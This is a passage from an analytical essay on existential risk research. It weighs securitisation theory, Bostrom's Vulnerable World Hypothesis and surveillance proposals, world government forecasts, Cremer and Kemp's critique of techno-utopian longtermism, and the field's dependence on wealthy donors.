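None of these replies addresses the charge that researchers ignore people who have lived through the end of their own society. The omission matters even by the field's own standards, because Parfit and Bostrom both rely on the assumption that survivors would rebuild civilisation. There is very little direct evidence about this, and some of the best should come from peoples who lost most of their institutions and made new ones.

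Whyte draws on several studies of how they did it. In the mid-twentieth century the United States moved many Indigenous families into large cities. Susan Lobo found that certain households, run by women she calls urban clan mothers, then provided beds, food, healing, ceremonies and links with home to people constantly on the move. Mishuana Goeman argues that the relocation policy had a major flaw, because the dominant culture didn't understand how readily people from different nations would form bonds with one another. Whyte calls this way of coping with change an "epistemology of coordination". People keep up relationships of care, consent and reciprocity, which let them act together when something goes wrong.

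Some of the lessons come from failures. Mary Arquette describes how the Haudenosaunee, responding to colonial pressures, took part in overhunting beavers for the fur trade. Violence, alcoholism and mistrust followed, and she says some people wonder whether their communities will ever recover. Her account is useful evidence against the assumption that survivors will naturally pull together.

Whyte admits that such relationships take a long time to establish, and that climate change may move faster. This is a serious problem in a fast-moving epidemic, because a health service can't spend twenty years earning people's trust before it offers them a vaccine. But that is a reason to start building trust earlier rather than give up on it, since a government that has spent decades breaking promises to a community will find it much harder to persuade people there to be vaccinated quickly.

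The evidence is also limited because the families who moved to the cities rebuilt their networks inside a working industrial economy, with shops, buses and telephones. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such economy, but they also might not face a hostile government trying to assimilate them, as the families did.

Researchers who want this knowledge would also have to seek it differently from Hanson, who wanted hunter-gatherers in the refuge because they could find food. Whyte's examples suggest that keeping a group together may be as important as feeding it, and outsiders can't store that ability in a bunker. Researchers would have to ask Indigenous communities for help, and some of those communities might first want to discuss what kind of society their help would serve.

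## What happens when humanity becomes something to be secured?

A government that believes survival is at stake may not wait for that discussion. In wartime, governments censor newspapers, intern foreigners and conscript the young, and most citizens put up with it because they think the alternative is worse. Securitisation theory tries to explain how people come to accept such measures.

Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other members of the Copenhagen School developed securitisation theory in the 1990s. They treated security as something people do with words. A speaker, usually someone in authority, declares that something valuable, traditionally the state, faces a threat to its existence. The theory calls this valuable thing the referent object. The speaker adds that ordinary politics is too slow and that the danger justifies exceptional measures. If the audience agrees, the speaker has securitised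 the issue. The threat needn't be real, and people can ignore a real threat if nobody with authority describes it this way.

*Climate Change and Global Security* (2022), an article in an international law journal, reports that critics associate securitisation with more executive power, secrecy, state violence, the suspension of individual rights and a weaker rule of law.

### From the state to humankind

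In *Existential Security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears made humankind the referent object, the thing to be secured. He focused on human-made dangers that could cause at least the collapse of civilisation and at worst human extinction.

Sears thought both existing frameworks for security policy had serious limitations. "Human security" concerns the safety of individuals. A programme that protects villagers from malaria may do much good without making nuclear war less likely. Sears thought the other framework, "national security", could make matters worse. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, another of his papers, argues that countries now depend on one another for survival, which makes it doubtful that each can protect itself by arming against the rest. The people of a state that won a nuclear war might still starve in the nuclear winter that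 followed. Considine's *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (2025) describes survival itself as having become "premised on the threat of total annihilation".

Sears kept the rest of the theory. He wrote that the logic of security, protecting something from threats to its survival, is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". His critics think he was wrong about this.

### What changes when the object changes

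Tom Hobson of the Cambridge centre and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds replied to Sears in *Existential security* (2023). They credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security to a field that had mostly taken the idea for granted, but they doubt that anyone can replace the state with humanity as the thing to be secured and leave everything else unchanged.

Critics argue that naming humanity as the thing to protect helps to construct it, by treating billions of people, and perhaps their descendants, as one vulnerable population. This hides differences in who produces the danger and who is exposed to it. The word also has a history of excluding people, since those who called themselves civilised used to class others with nature, as "savages". The definition matters most when governments decide which dangers count as threats to humanity, because they then have to choose in practice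 which meaning of the word to use.

They next distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an army massing on the border, has a direct path to harm. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible later, such as a laboratory technique that someone might misuse. Governments can defeat an army, but the conditions for future harm are almost everywhere, so measures against them have no natural limit. Wars end, and mass vaccination against smallpox stopped once the disease was gone, but nobody will ever be able to say that there are no more dangerous inventions to come.

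Yet societies control many diffuse risks through building codes, food inspections and insurance, without declaring an emergency. The problem arises when a government uses wartime powers against risks this broad, a combination that Cremer and Kemp had already noticed in Bostrom's work. A researcher could accept this objection and reserve exceptional measures for definite threats, such as a comet on a known course.

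Hobson and Corry also think the language of security brings in the habits of the state. Around 1940, institutions of national security began to replace ministries of war, above all in the United States, and Wæver based his theory on their language. He used it to criticise scholars who wanted to call poverty, gender inequality and the environment security issues, because they hadn't considered how thinking in terms of "us and them" would affect those subjects. In the same way, the language of planetary security might bring in a planetary state unnoticed.

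Sears could answer that he shared the worry about national security and changed the referent object to get away from it. Hobson and Corry don't claim he was bound to fail. Wæver thought the meaning of security changes, though slowly, and Hobson and Corry leave open whether it can change enough.

### Schmitt's suspicion

Their last objection is that whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it gains the power to decide for everyone. They call this the "Schmittian lesson", after the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933.

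In 1922 Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. A constitution can't list every emergency in advance, so somebody has to declare that an emergency exists and that the usual rules no longer apply. If the emergency concerns all of humanity, whoever declares it has a claim to power over the whole world.

Ten years later, in *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt argued that humanity as such cannot wage war, because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet. He thought that a state claiming to fight for humanity still has its own interests, but can now treat its opponent without restraint, as an enemy of humanity. Adapting a line from the French anarchist Proudhon, he wrote that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat.

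Hobson and Corry share this suspicion but not the politics behind it. They fear that a "global security elite" would work through the existing hierarchy of states, and they point out that liberal governments have often justified wars as protecting life. They doubt that the shared human consciousness Chakrabarty hopes for would help, since any idea of the common interest comes from people in a particular political position.

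Schmitt was right that talk of humanity can disguise a grab for power, but so can talk of the nation. His own party killed millions in the name of a nation and a race. His suspicion is therefore a poor reason to prefer national security to Sears's alternative, and a better reason to ask whom a proposed measure would restrain. A government that invokes humanity while inspecting other countries' missiles deserves more suspicion than one that does so while dismantling its own, since it is hard to see how giving up weapons could be a grab for power.

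Sears himself took the problem seriously. After reading Mitchell and Chaudhury's article on white apocalyptic visions, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference". Belfield (2023), a colleague at the Cambridge centre, quotes these remarks in the tribute *Nathan Sears*.

### A world full of suspects

Hobson and Corry's main example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks nobody has drawn one yet, though he notes that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who hadn't invented them. As an example, he imagines that the physicist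 Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, so that sooner or later any science student could have made one.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also want many different things, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting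 over a decade.

Bostrom considers slowing down dangerous research, changing people's motives and restricting access to materials, and finds that each would help only in some cases. A general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around the neck. Software monitors the recordings and alerts a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. The names sound ironic, but he thinks the system may soon be affordable.

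Global governance would be necessary because one careless country could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom writes that if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. He adds that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would in theory be satisfactory.

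This is close to what Hobson and Corry fear. Everyone is a possible suspect, and if no defence against the invention exists, the emergency never ends. But they overstate Bostrom's position when they write that he advocates extensive exceptional measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against.

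He also warns that surveillance could help despots survive and let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everybody. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He wants the police to have this power only over acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it. He would start with narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and tighter control of DNA synthesis.

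A black ball might give only hours or days of warning, so Bostrom thinks the surveillance system may have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He would restrict the system to acts that nearly everyone condemns, but whoever controls the cameras might be able to change that rule.

Bostrom's own principles give a further reason for caution. Under his definition, a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would not be existential, because civilisation could recover, but a permanent world tyranny would be. Suppose an invention were certain to devastate civilisation, and one such devastation in fifty ended in extinction or permanent collapse. Preventing it would lower existential risk by two percentage points. If the surveillance system raised the risk of permanent tyranny by more than two points, maxipok, his rule of maximising the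 chance of avoiding existential disaster, would require accepting the devastation. If there were only a 50% chance that the invention is possible, an increase of more than one point would be enough.

He could reply that a careful surveillance project, begun in calm times, might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project built in a panic. Nobody knows whether that is true. People who don't follow maxipok would consider preventing 1.2 billion deaths very important in itself, and might tolerate a greater risk of tyranny to do so.

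### Do states securitise too little?

Sears thought that governments hardly ever treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. If he was right, it would be strange to worry that they do so too often. In his dissertation, which *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* summarises, he examined why they fail to do so. He covered the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942-1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968-1972), and artificial intelligence from 2014.

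He found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. No world body has the authority to speak for humanity, so the great powers do so together or not at all. They put national security first when they fear one another more than the danger they share. In another paper he examined eight leading states and concluded that only the United States, Russia and China had the material capacity to threaten humanity's existence.

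*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) develops his argument about the bomb. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, leading scientists called for international control after the war and some people wanted a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, so much depended on nuclear weapons that giving them up had become difficult. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, but most don't list it among their country's biggest problems, partly because it seems distant and partly because they feel they can do nothing about it.

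Calling a danger existential doesn't by itself lead to emergency powers. *“Existentially” threatening?* (2025), a conference paper, makes the same observation about climate change and nuclear war, where action to match the words is "notably absent".

But Sears's explanation also supports Hobson and Corry, because it shows how readily states turn a danger to everyone into a reason to arm. Bostrom recounts that after Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic weapons, the American government set up the Manhattan Project and built the bomb as fast as it could. The warning did lead to exceptional measures, but they were measures to build the weapon. Many of the scientists later favoured international control, but by then they had little influence.

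The cases that Sears counted as successes raise a similar doubt. Belfield reports that the great powers agreed to treat nuclear proliferation as an existential threat but did not agree to prohibit nuclear weapons. Much as Schmitt would have predicted, they rejected the policy that would restrain them and accepted the one that mainly restrains other countries.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better example of restraint, since it applied to the great powers too. Belfield doubts that it succeeded, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He suggests that the control of anti-ballistic missiles is a clearer example of great-power cooperation. The two superpowers limited those missiles in a 1972 treaty, which they reached through ordinary negotiation.

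### World government as a forecast

If the great powers are the obstacle, global institutions above them might remove it. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, that a world system of governance is likely to emerge and would significantly lower the risk of extinction. They define this as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority people see as legitimate, and make cooperation easier. It could be anything from a voluntary union of states to a single world state.

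Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of thought in international relations. Some realists, who see states as competing for security, have held since 1945 that nuclear weapons leave a choice between a global monopoly of force and destruction. The constructivist Alexander Wendt expects a world state, perhaps within 200 years, because people and nations struggle to be recognized as equals and he thinks only a world state could guarantee this. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to bind countries together until war is practically impossible, as it is within the European Union. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25% of economic output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

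Jebari and Adler make a fairly strong case that such a system would lower the risk. Competing great powers take chances they would otherwise avoid. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, accidentally released anthrax in 1979. The philosopher David Thorstad had objected that a world government would have only about twenty times as much incentive to prevent extinction as the American government, since it would be responsible for about twenty times as many people. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from ending the rivalry, whatever the new government's incentives.

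Jebari and Adler are less convincing about whether the system will emerge. The three schools disagree about what drives world politics, and from each they pick the writers who expect unity. John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realists, expects states to go on competing and thinks international institutions are mostly tools of the powerful. Jebari and Adler argue with him about whether a single state could ever project its power across the oceans, but they leave it to the liberals to answer his point about institutions.

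They also never weigh the danger of despotism. They include legitimacy in their definition, but that doesn't make the system that emerges any more likely to be legitimate. And because they consider only extinction, a world tyranny that kept everyone alive would count as an improvement. They treat the system's stability as an advantage, but if the system became a tyranny, its stability would leave people no hope of ending it.

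Two of their theorists have better answers than they do. Wendt thinks a world state that denied some people equal standing could not last, because they would keep struggling for it, although a surveillance system like the one Bostrom describes could make that struggle very difficult. Daniel Deudney, a realist who doesn't want a world state, proposes that governments place their most destructive weapons under shared controls, so that nobody can use them unless several separate authorities agree. If states could be persuaded to accept this, it would be a strong reply to Hobson and Corry, because it would protect everyone without creating a sovereign. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, also looks to better relations between the great powers and "common security".

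### Evidence for either fear

Hobson and Corry fear what governments might do in humanity's name, while Sears feared that they would do nothing. Both could be right, since a government can declare an emergency and give itself new powers without reducing the danger.

One way to test this is to look at climate change. *Climate Change and Global Security* notes that many government agencies and international institutions already call it a security issue, so researchers could compare what those bodies did before and after adopting the label. Faster cuts in emissions would support Sears, while tighter borders and more secrecy without faster cuts would support Hobson and Corry. If little changed, the label probably matters less than either side thinks.

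It would also help to know whether exceptional powers lapse. The COVID-19 pandemic provides unusually good evidence because dozens of governments, under different constitutions, took emergency measures against the same danger within a few months. If most of the powers expired on time, and those that lingered had no expiry date, writing expiry dates into emergency laws would address much of the fear about such powers.

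A study made up mostly of failures can't show that securitisation works when people try it properly. The most useful comparison would be between agreements that governments reached by invoking humanity's survival and those reached through ordinary bargaining. If states usually restrain themselves through routine diplomacy, as the superpowers did with anti-ballistic missiles, there is little reason to accept the dangers of emergency politics. Sears's case becomes much stronger if they do so only when leaders fear for everyone's survival.

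None of this would tell us how likely a worldwide surveillance system is to become a permanent tyranny, because nobody has ever built one. Police states have fallen before, but there were always other countries to shelter their exiles and show their citizens another way to live. A world government would have no neighbours, so its tyranny would probably last longer than we would expect from the historical record.

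## Does the framework leave out the social causes of risk?

An earthquake's death toll depends on how well people's houses are built as well as on how hard the ground shakes. Disaster researchers have long considered both the hazard and people's vulnerability to it. *Democratising Risk* argues that existential risk researchers mostly study the hazards, and that their methods are "not yet fit for purpose" and may even increase harm.

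Cremer and Kemp wrote as insiders. When they announced *Democratising Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, they said they were both longtermists, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind. A revised version of the paper came out in September 2024 in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by two researchers associated with the Cambridge centre.

### How dominant is the techno-utopian approach?

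The techno-utopian approach combines transhumanism and strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. On that view, creating a happy person can count for as much as making existing people happier.

Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a deliberately pure description that no actual book has to match. People speak of capitalism in the same way, although no two capitalist countries are alike. This is a legitimate way to describe a body of thought, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because an author who rejects transhumanism may still count as part of the approach. Their critique therefore depends heavily on the evidence that the approach dominates the field.

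Part of that evidence is a count of citations from May 2021. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), by Liu, Lauta and Maas, one of the few papers to propose a different way of thinking about existential risk, had 24. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers had been in print for nineteen and eight years, and the 2018 paper for three. The totals differ by a factor of about forty-four, but Bostrom's papers each averaged only about five times as many citations a year. Some of the citations to Bostrom also come from critics who think he is wrong.

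The popular books are better evidence. Cremer and Kemp find the approach in *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and almost every other widely read text on existential risk. Yet some readers of their drafts told them there was no such approach, or that it certainly wasn't dominant. After publication, one reader who had spent five or six years on extinction risk said they had never felt drawn to strong longtermism or transhumanism, and saw extinction as the limiting case of ordinary risk studies. Both descriptions of the field may be accurate, since a few famous books can shape how outsiders see it while most of its members work on food supplies or pandemics.

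### Unrepresentative views

Cremer and Kemp object that a field which speaks for all of humanity relies on values that few people hold. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism, so support for it must be lower, and support for total utilitarianism lower still, but we can't tell from the survey figure by how much.

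Cremer and Kemp's evidence on transhumanism is thinner. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered only people who had joined the association, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many others would accept some of its ideas if asked.

Unpopular premises may be true. People who opposed slavery, for example, were once a small minority in most slave-owning societies. Cremer and Kemp accept that how widely a moral view is held doesn't show whether it is right. They argue that relying on a single unusual moral theory is risky because nobody knows which theory is correct.

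Philosophers can handle this kind of uncertainty by weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. But when the future population could be huge, this method tends to favour total utilitarianism even for someone who thinks the theory is probably false. Suppose she gives total utilitarianism a 5% chance of being true, and a 95% chance to a theory that counts only the eight billion people now alive. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the utilitarian part of the calculation weighs more than 60,000 times as much as the rest, so she would end up acting almost exactly like a convinced utilitarian.

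Defenders can also argue that it is good for people with different values to specialise. Those who care a great deal about the distant future could concentrate on one small field while everybody else runs the hospitals and schools, and each group would get more of what it cares about. This is a good argument about how people may spend their own careers, but a much weaker one about proposals that would change everyone's life, such as worldwide surveillance.

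Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving "humanity's potential" undefined until the long reflection. Cremer and Kemp answer that people can't tell whether they have reached safety until they know which futures count as dangerous. They also think Ord still relies on his own values, because he counts a permanent loss of agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They say it is unclear why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent. A reader of *Democratising Risk* on the forum replied that a future in which 48.6% of infants and children died would be abhorrent. This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on a techno-utopian premise, since almost nobody wants their children to die. But it only gives people a reason to keep farming and medicine, not to settle the galaxy.

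*Democratising Risk* proposes separating questions that the usual definitions combine. Philosophers would ask how bad it would be if humanity died out in "extinction ethics", and compare different forms of society, present and future, in "existential ethics". Scientists could study what makes global catastrophes and extinction more likely without waiting for those questions to be settled. Separating the questions would at least prevent some confusion. Journalists, for example, have often reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and permanent tyranny.

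### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Liu and colleagues brought the disaster researchers' way of thinking into the field. A hazard is the external source of danger, such as a virus. Vulnerability is a weakness in human society that makes people more likely to succumb, such as a health service without enough nurses. Exposure describes how far, and in what way, the hazard and the weakness come into contact. They write existential risk as the product of the three:

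Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" largely accepts Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid, but argues that researchers have explored too few of the ways they could come about, concentrating on single events that kill everyone fairly quickly. In a "boring apocalypse", no single event would be enough. Institutions would fail, people would stop trusting the authorities, and a hazard that a healthier society could have survived would complete the collapse.

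To see why the multiplication matters, suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a volcanic eruption that ruins harvests over much of the world. The eruption would leave 3.2 billion people short of food, and 5% of them would die.

| Change | Chance of eruption | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 160 million | 16 million |
| Halve the hazard | 5% | 160 million | 8 million |
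| Halve the exposure | 10% | 80 million | 8 million |
| Halve the vulnerability | 10% | 80 million | 8 million |
| Halve all three | 5% | 40 million | 2 million |

Halving the vulnerability does as much good, on average, as halving the hazard. Nobody knows how to make eruptions less likely, but governments can reduce vulnerability by storing grain and making sure that poor people can buy it. A researcher who looked only at the hazard might miss these measures and conclude that nothing could be done.

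Halving the hazard and halving the vulnerability reduce average deaths equally, but the first makes the disaster rarer while the second makes it less deadly. If civilisation could survive 80 million deaths but not 160 million, reducing vulnerability would be far better.

The formula also makes the three factors look more independent than they are. Liu and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities that come with being human from those that people create through neglect, badly designed measures or deliberate choice. Under the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, the superpowers deliberately left their cities open to attack, hoping to make an attack less likely. A government that relied only on the formula might have built missile defences to reduce its vulnerability, without considering that they could make an attack more likely.

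Cremer and Kemp add a fourth factor, the harm that responses do. Their example is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, which may not look like a global catastrophe by itself. But if a nuclear war or a solar storm stopped the spraying while it was masking a lot of warming, the planet would heat up very quickly. Someone who assessed the spraying, the war and the warming separately would miss this.

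For the same reason, they think "Is climate change an existential risk?" is a bad question, and would rather ask how much climate change adds to the chance of extinction, given the other things that might go wrong. They fear that a field looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction", and that artificial intelligence gets priority because nobody can yet rule out the stories about it.

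This last complaint goes too far. A new technology has no record of past disasters, so a field that studied only well-documented dangers would always be late. Studying vulnerability also requires speculation, because nobody has data on how a global industrial society collapses. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility, partly to avoid "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for an enormous magical reward that you can't quite rule out. But whether a danger passes the threshold depends on how finely people divide it. A 1% risk passes a threshold of 0.1%, but if the same risk is described as a hundred separate scenarios, each with a 0.01% chance, they all fall below it.

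The approach has spread since 2018, and the anthology's introductory note to Liu and colleagues describes it as "now widely adopted". *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which looked for hazards that could escalate to a global or existential catastrophe when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

### What history adds to the list of causes

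The formula was designed for dangers such as earthquakes, which nobody chooses. When people build the hazard, a researcher also has to ask why they built it. Cremer and Kemp think the field often skips this step because its best-known authors treat new technology as something that simply arrives.

They give a counterexample from the industrial revolution. Early on, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-burning steam engines. Factory owners still chose steam because they could put the engines in cities, where they could hire plenty of desperate people. If that is right, coal replaced water power partly because of the relation between employers and workers, and someone who looked only at the machines would not have predicted it.

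Their case that governments can turn down a technology is weaker. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention then banned hostile weather modification. Research seems to have declined afterwards. But a weapon that works poorly is much easier to give up, so the convention is weak evidence that states would give up one that wins wars.

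Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) takes the historical argument much further. He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because they rest on domination, and argues that they arose where rulers could seize stored food, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. As elites took more for themselves, their societies became more unequal and less able to cope with drought, disease or invasion. If a kingdom fell during a drought, Kemp would ask why it had survived earlier droughts and what its rulers had done since, whereas a historian who starts from the hazard might say that the drought destroyed it.

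He also argues that ordinary people often benefited from a collapse, since they no longer had to support the rulers. Skeletons suggest, for example, that people grew taller after the fall of the western Roman empire. He thinks a collapse today would be far worse, because of nuclear weapons and because so many people depend on global trade for food.

Historians disagree about how benign the ancient collapses were. Twenty years before Kemp's book, Bryan Ward-Perkins, a historian of Rome, argued that the end of Roman rule in the West had been a material disaster for ordinary people as well as the rich. Good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins had been common even in modest households, and they became rare. People could still have grown taller afterwards, because if war and disease had reduced the population, the survivors would have had more land each and could have eaten better. Greater height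 is therefore poor evidence that the collapse was good for the people who lived through it.

Inequality is also too common to explain much on its own. Ancient Egypt was extremely unequal and lasted, with interruptions, for about three thousand years. Cremer and Kemp cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who finds that inequality within countries keeps rising until a plague, a revolution, a mass war or the fall of the state brings it down. This finding is about what ends inequality, and it doesn't show that inequality caused the plague.

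Even so, Kemp's question gives existential risk researchers a reason to study whether unequal or badly governed societies handle shocks worse. They could test this on recent epidemics and famines without accepting his account of Rome.

### When the remedy does the harm

Hobson and Corry worried about what governments might do in humanity's name. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to include such effects, which they call "response risk", in the assessment, just as doctors consider a vaccine's side effects before recommending it.

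The best example in *Democratising Risk* comes from the Cold War, when fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". The response to an existential danger became part of the danger, because everyone's survival now depended on the president's judgement.

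Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. They take this as a sign that such powers make things worse. The correlation might also arise because governments use more emergency powers when a response is already failing.

Some of the responses critics fear are still proposals. In his early work, Bostrom argued that a country might have to act first, without anyone else's agreement, if another country went ahead with a technology that could destroy the biosphere. He wrote that the decision to go ahead would itself count as aggression, but a country acting on that view could start a war over a false alarm.

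They make a similar point about artificial intelligence. The Precipice accepts that slowing its development could reduce the risk, but it recommends research on making advanced systems safe instead of a moratorium. If that research also helps companies build the systems sooner, it could increase the risk. This criticism was fair in 2021, but it no longer describes the whole field, since Yudkowsky and Soares now want an international halt.

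In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp wrote that it was unclear why differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies and slowing down others, should be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones. In one of the most pointed replies on the forum, a reader thought it egregious to say so without giving the case for the policy. An obvious argument for it is that a ban works only if nearly everyone obeys it, whereas one laboratory can speed up a vaccine. Cremer and Kemp answered that no body of peer-reviewed evidence supported giving the policy a central role. They could have added that the other half of the policy, slowing down a dangerous technology, requires the same cooperation as a ban.

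Readers also complained that the paper made Bostrom's conditional argument for surveillance sound like a recommendation. Cremer and Kemp replied that what matters is how people read him, and that he had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. It is reasonable to judge anyone who writes about emergencies by how people read them. That includes critics, because a minister could read *Democratising Risk* as a reason to stop worrying about artificial intelligence.

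### Who should judge?

Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is to make the field more democratic. They want researchers from more varied backgrounds, and they want citizens' assemblies to consider the field's proposals before governments adopt them. They argue that ordinary people, who will bear the risks, should help decide which ones are worth taking.

They also think democracies make better decisions. They rely on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the individually most able. But the problem-solvers in that model agree about which answers are better, and are only looking for the best one. People who argue about the future of humanity often disagree about what would count as a good answer, so applying the result to them requires a further argument.

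More helpful evidence comes from actual democracies, which rarely suffer famines and whose citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject any policy that might kill a large part of the electorate. This gives some protection to people who can vote, but much less to people in other countries, such as the seventy million whom Nixon, an elected president, said he could kill.

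People who don't exist yet can't vote, and one forum reader criticised the paper for not mentioning how hard it is to include them. Longtermists can argue that a democracy of the living is in this respect an oligarchy, since a small part of humanity decides for everyone who comes later. But anyone who speaks for future people will be alive now and have their own opinions. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could speak for them at least as credibly as a philosophy institute.

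An assembly can decide how much surveillance people should accept in return for a lower risk of a pandemic, but not how likely a pandemic is. If the field put its probability estimates to a vote, they would get worse.

### Who pays?

The field depends heavily on a few very rich people. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, and later started a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that draws on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million. According to *Democratising Risk*, Open Philanthropy had spent $196 million on potential risks from artificial intelligence (not all of it on existential risk), $99 million on biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million on global catastrophic risks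 by December 2021.

These sums show that donors could influence the field, but not whether they did. In their forum post, Cremer and Kemp reported that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

Several funders answered in the same thread. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to find money for critical work. Another grant-maker wrote that the paper wouldn't count against its authors in his decisions. Someone writing on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted the funder's anger did not speak for it. These assurances are welcome, but researchers may still censor themselves if they believe that donors would punish them, even if no donor would. The paper's later appearance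 in the anthology shows that the field's editors were willing to publish it.

Donors can influence a field without anyone changing their mind for money. They naturally support people whose work they admire, and after some years there are more of those people, with more students and publications. One forum reader saw no problem here, and asked whether a Christian foundation could prefer applicants who agree with the Bible. It could, but the number of people a foundation employs who share its views would then not be evidence that those views are correct.

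Cremer and Kemp wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies. One reader asked who would do this, since most of these bodies are private foundations. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to fund critics deliberately is more practical, and so is publishing the reasons for grants. To find out whether money has changed the field's conclusions, somebody would have to compare researchers who depend on these donors with publicly funded researchers who study the same dangers. The comparison would be especially worthwhile for artificial intelligence, because some donors made their fortunes in technology.

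*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) goes further and claims that the field's main narratives support the technology industry's outlook and ambitions. Grba relies more on similarities between their ideas than on evidence that the industry got what it wanted. An AI company might well benefit when people describe its product as almost unimaginably powerful, but it is harder to see how the company benefits when they also ask governments to ban the product.

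Crary (2023), a philosophical critic of longtermism, describes a similar story that journalists tell, in which longtermists raise money for their movement by indulging its donors' fantasies. She thinks the story is correct but "desperately incomplete". Even if every donor were self-interested, critics would still have to show what was wrong with the longtermists' arguments.

### Can the field's own model include social causes?

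A year before Cremer and Kemp's paper, researchers at Oxford published a model that can accommodate much of this. *Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: a catastrophe begins, grows to a global scale, and then reaches everyone. The defences against these stages are prevention, response and resilience, respectively.

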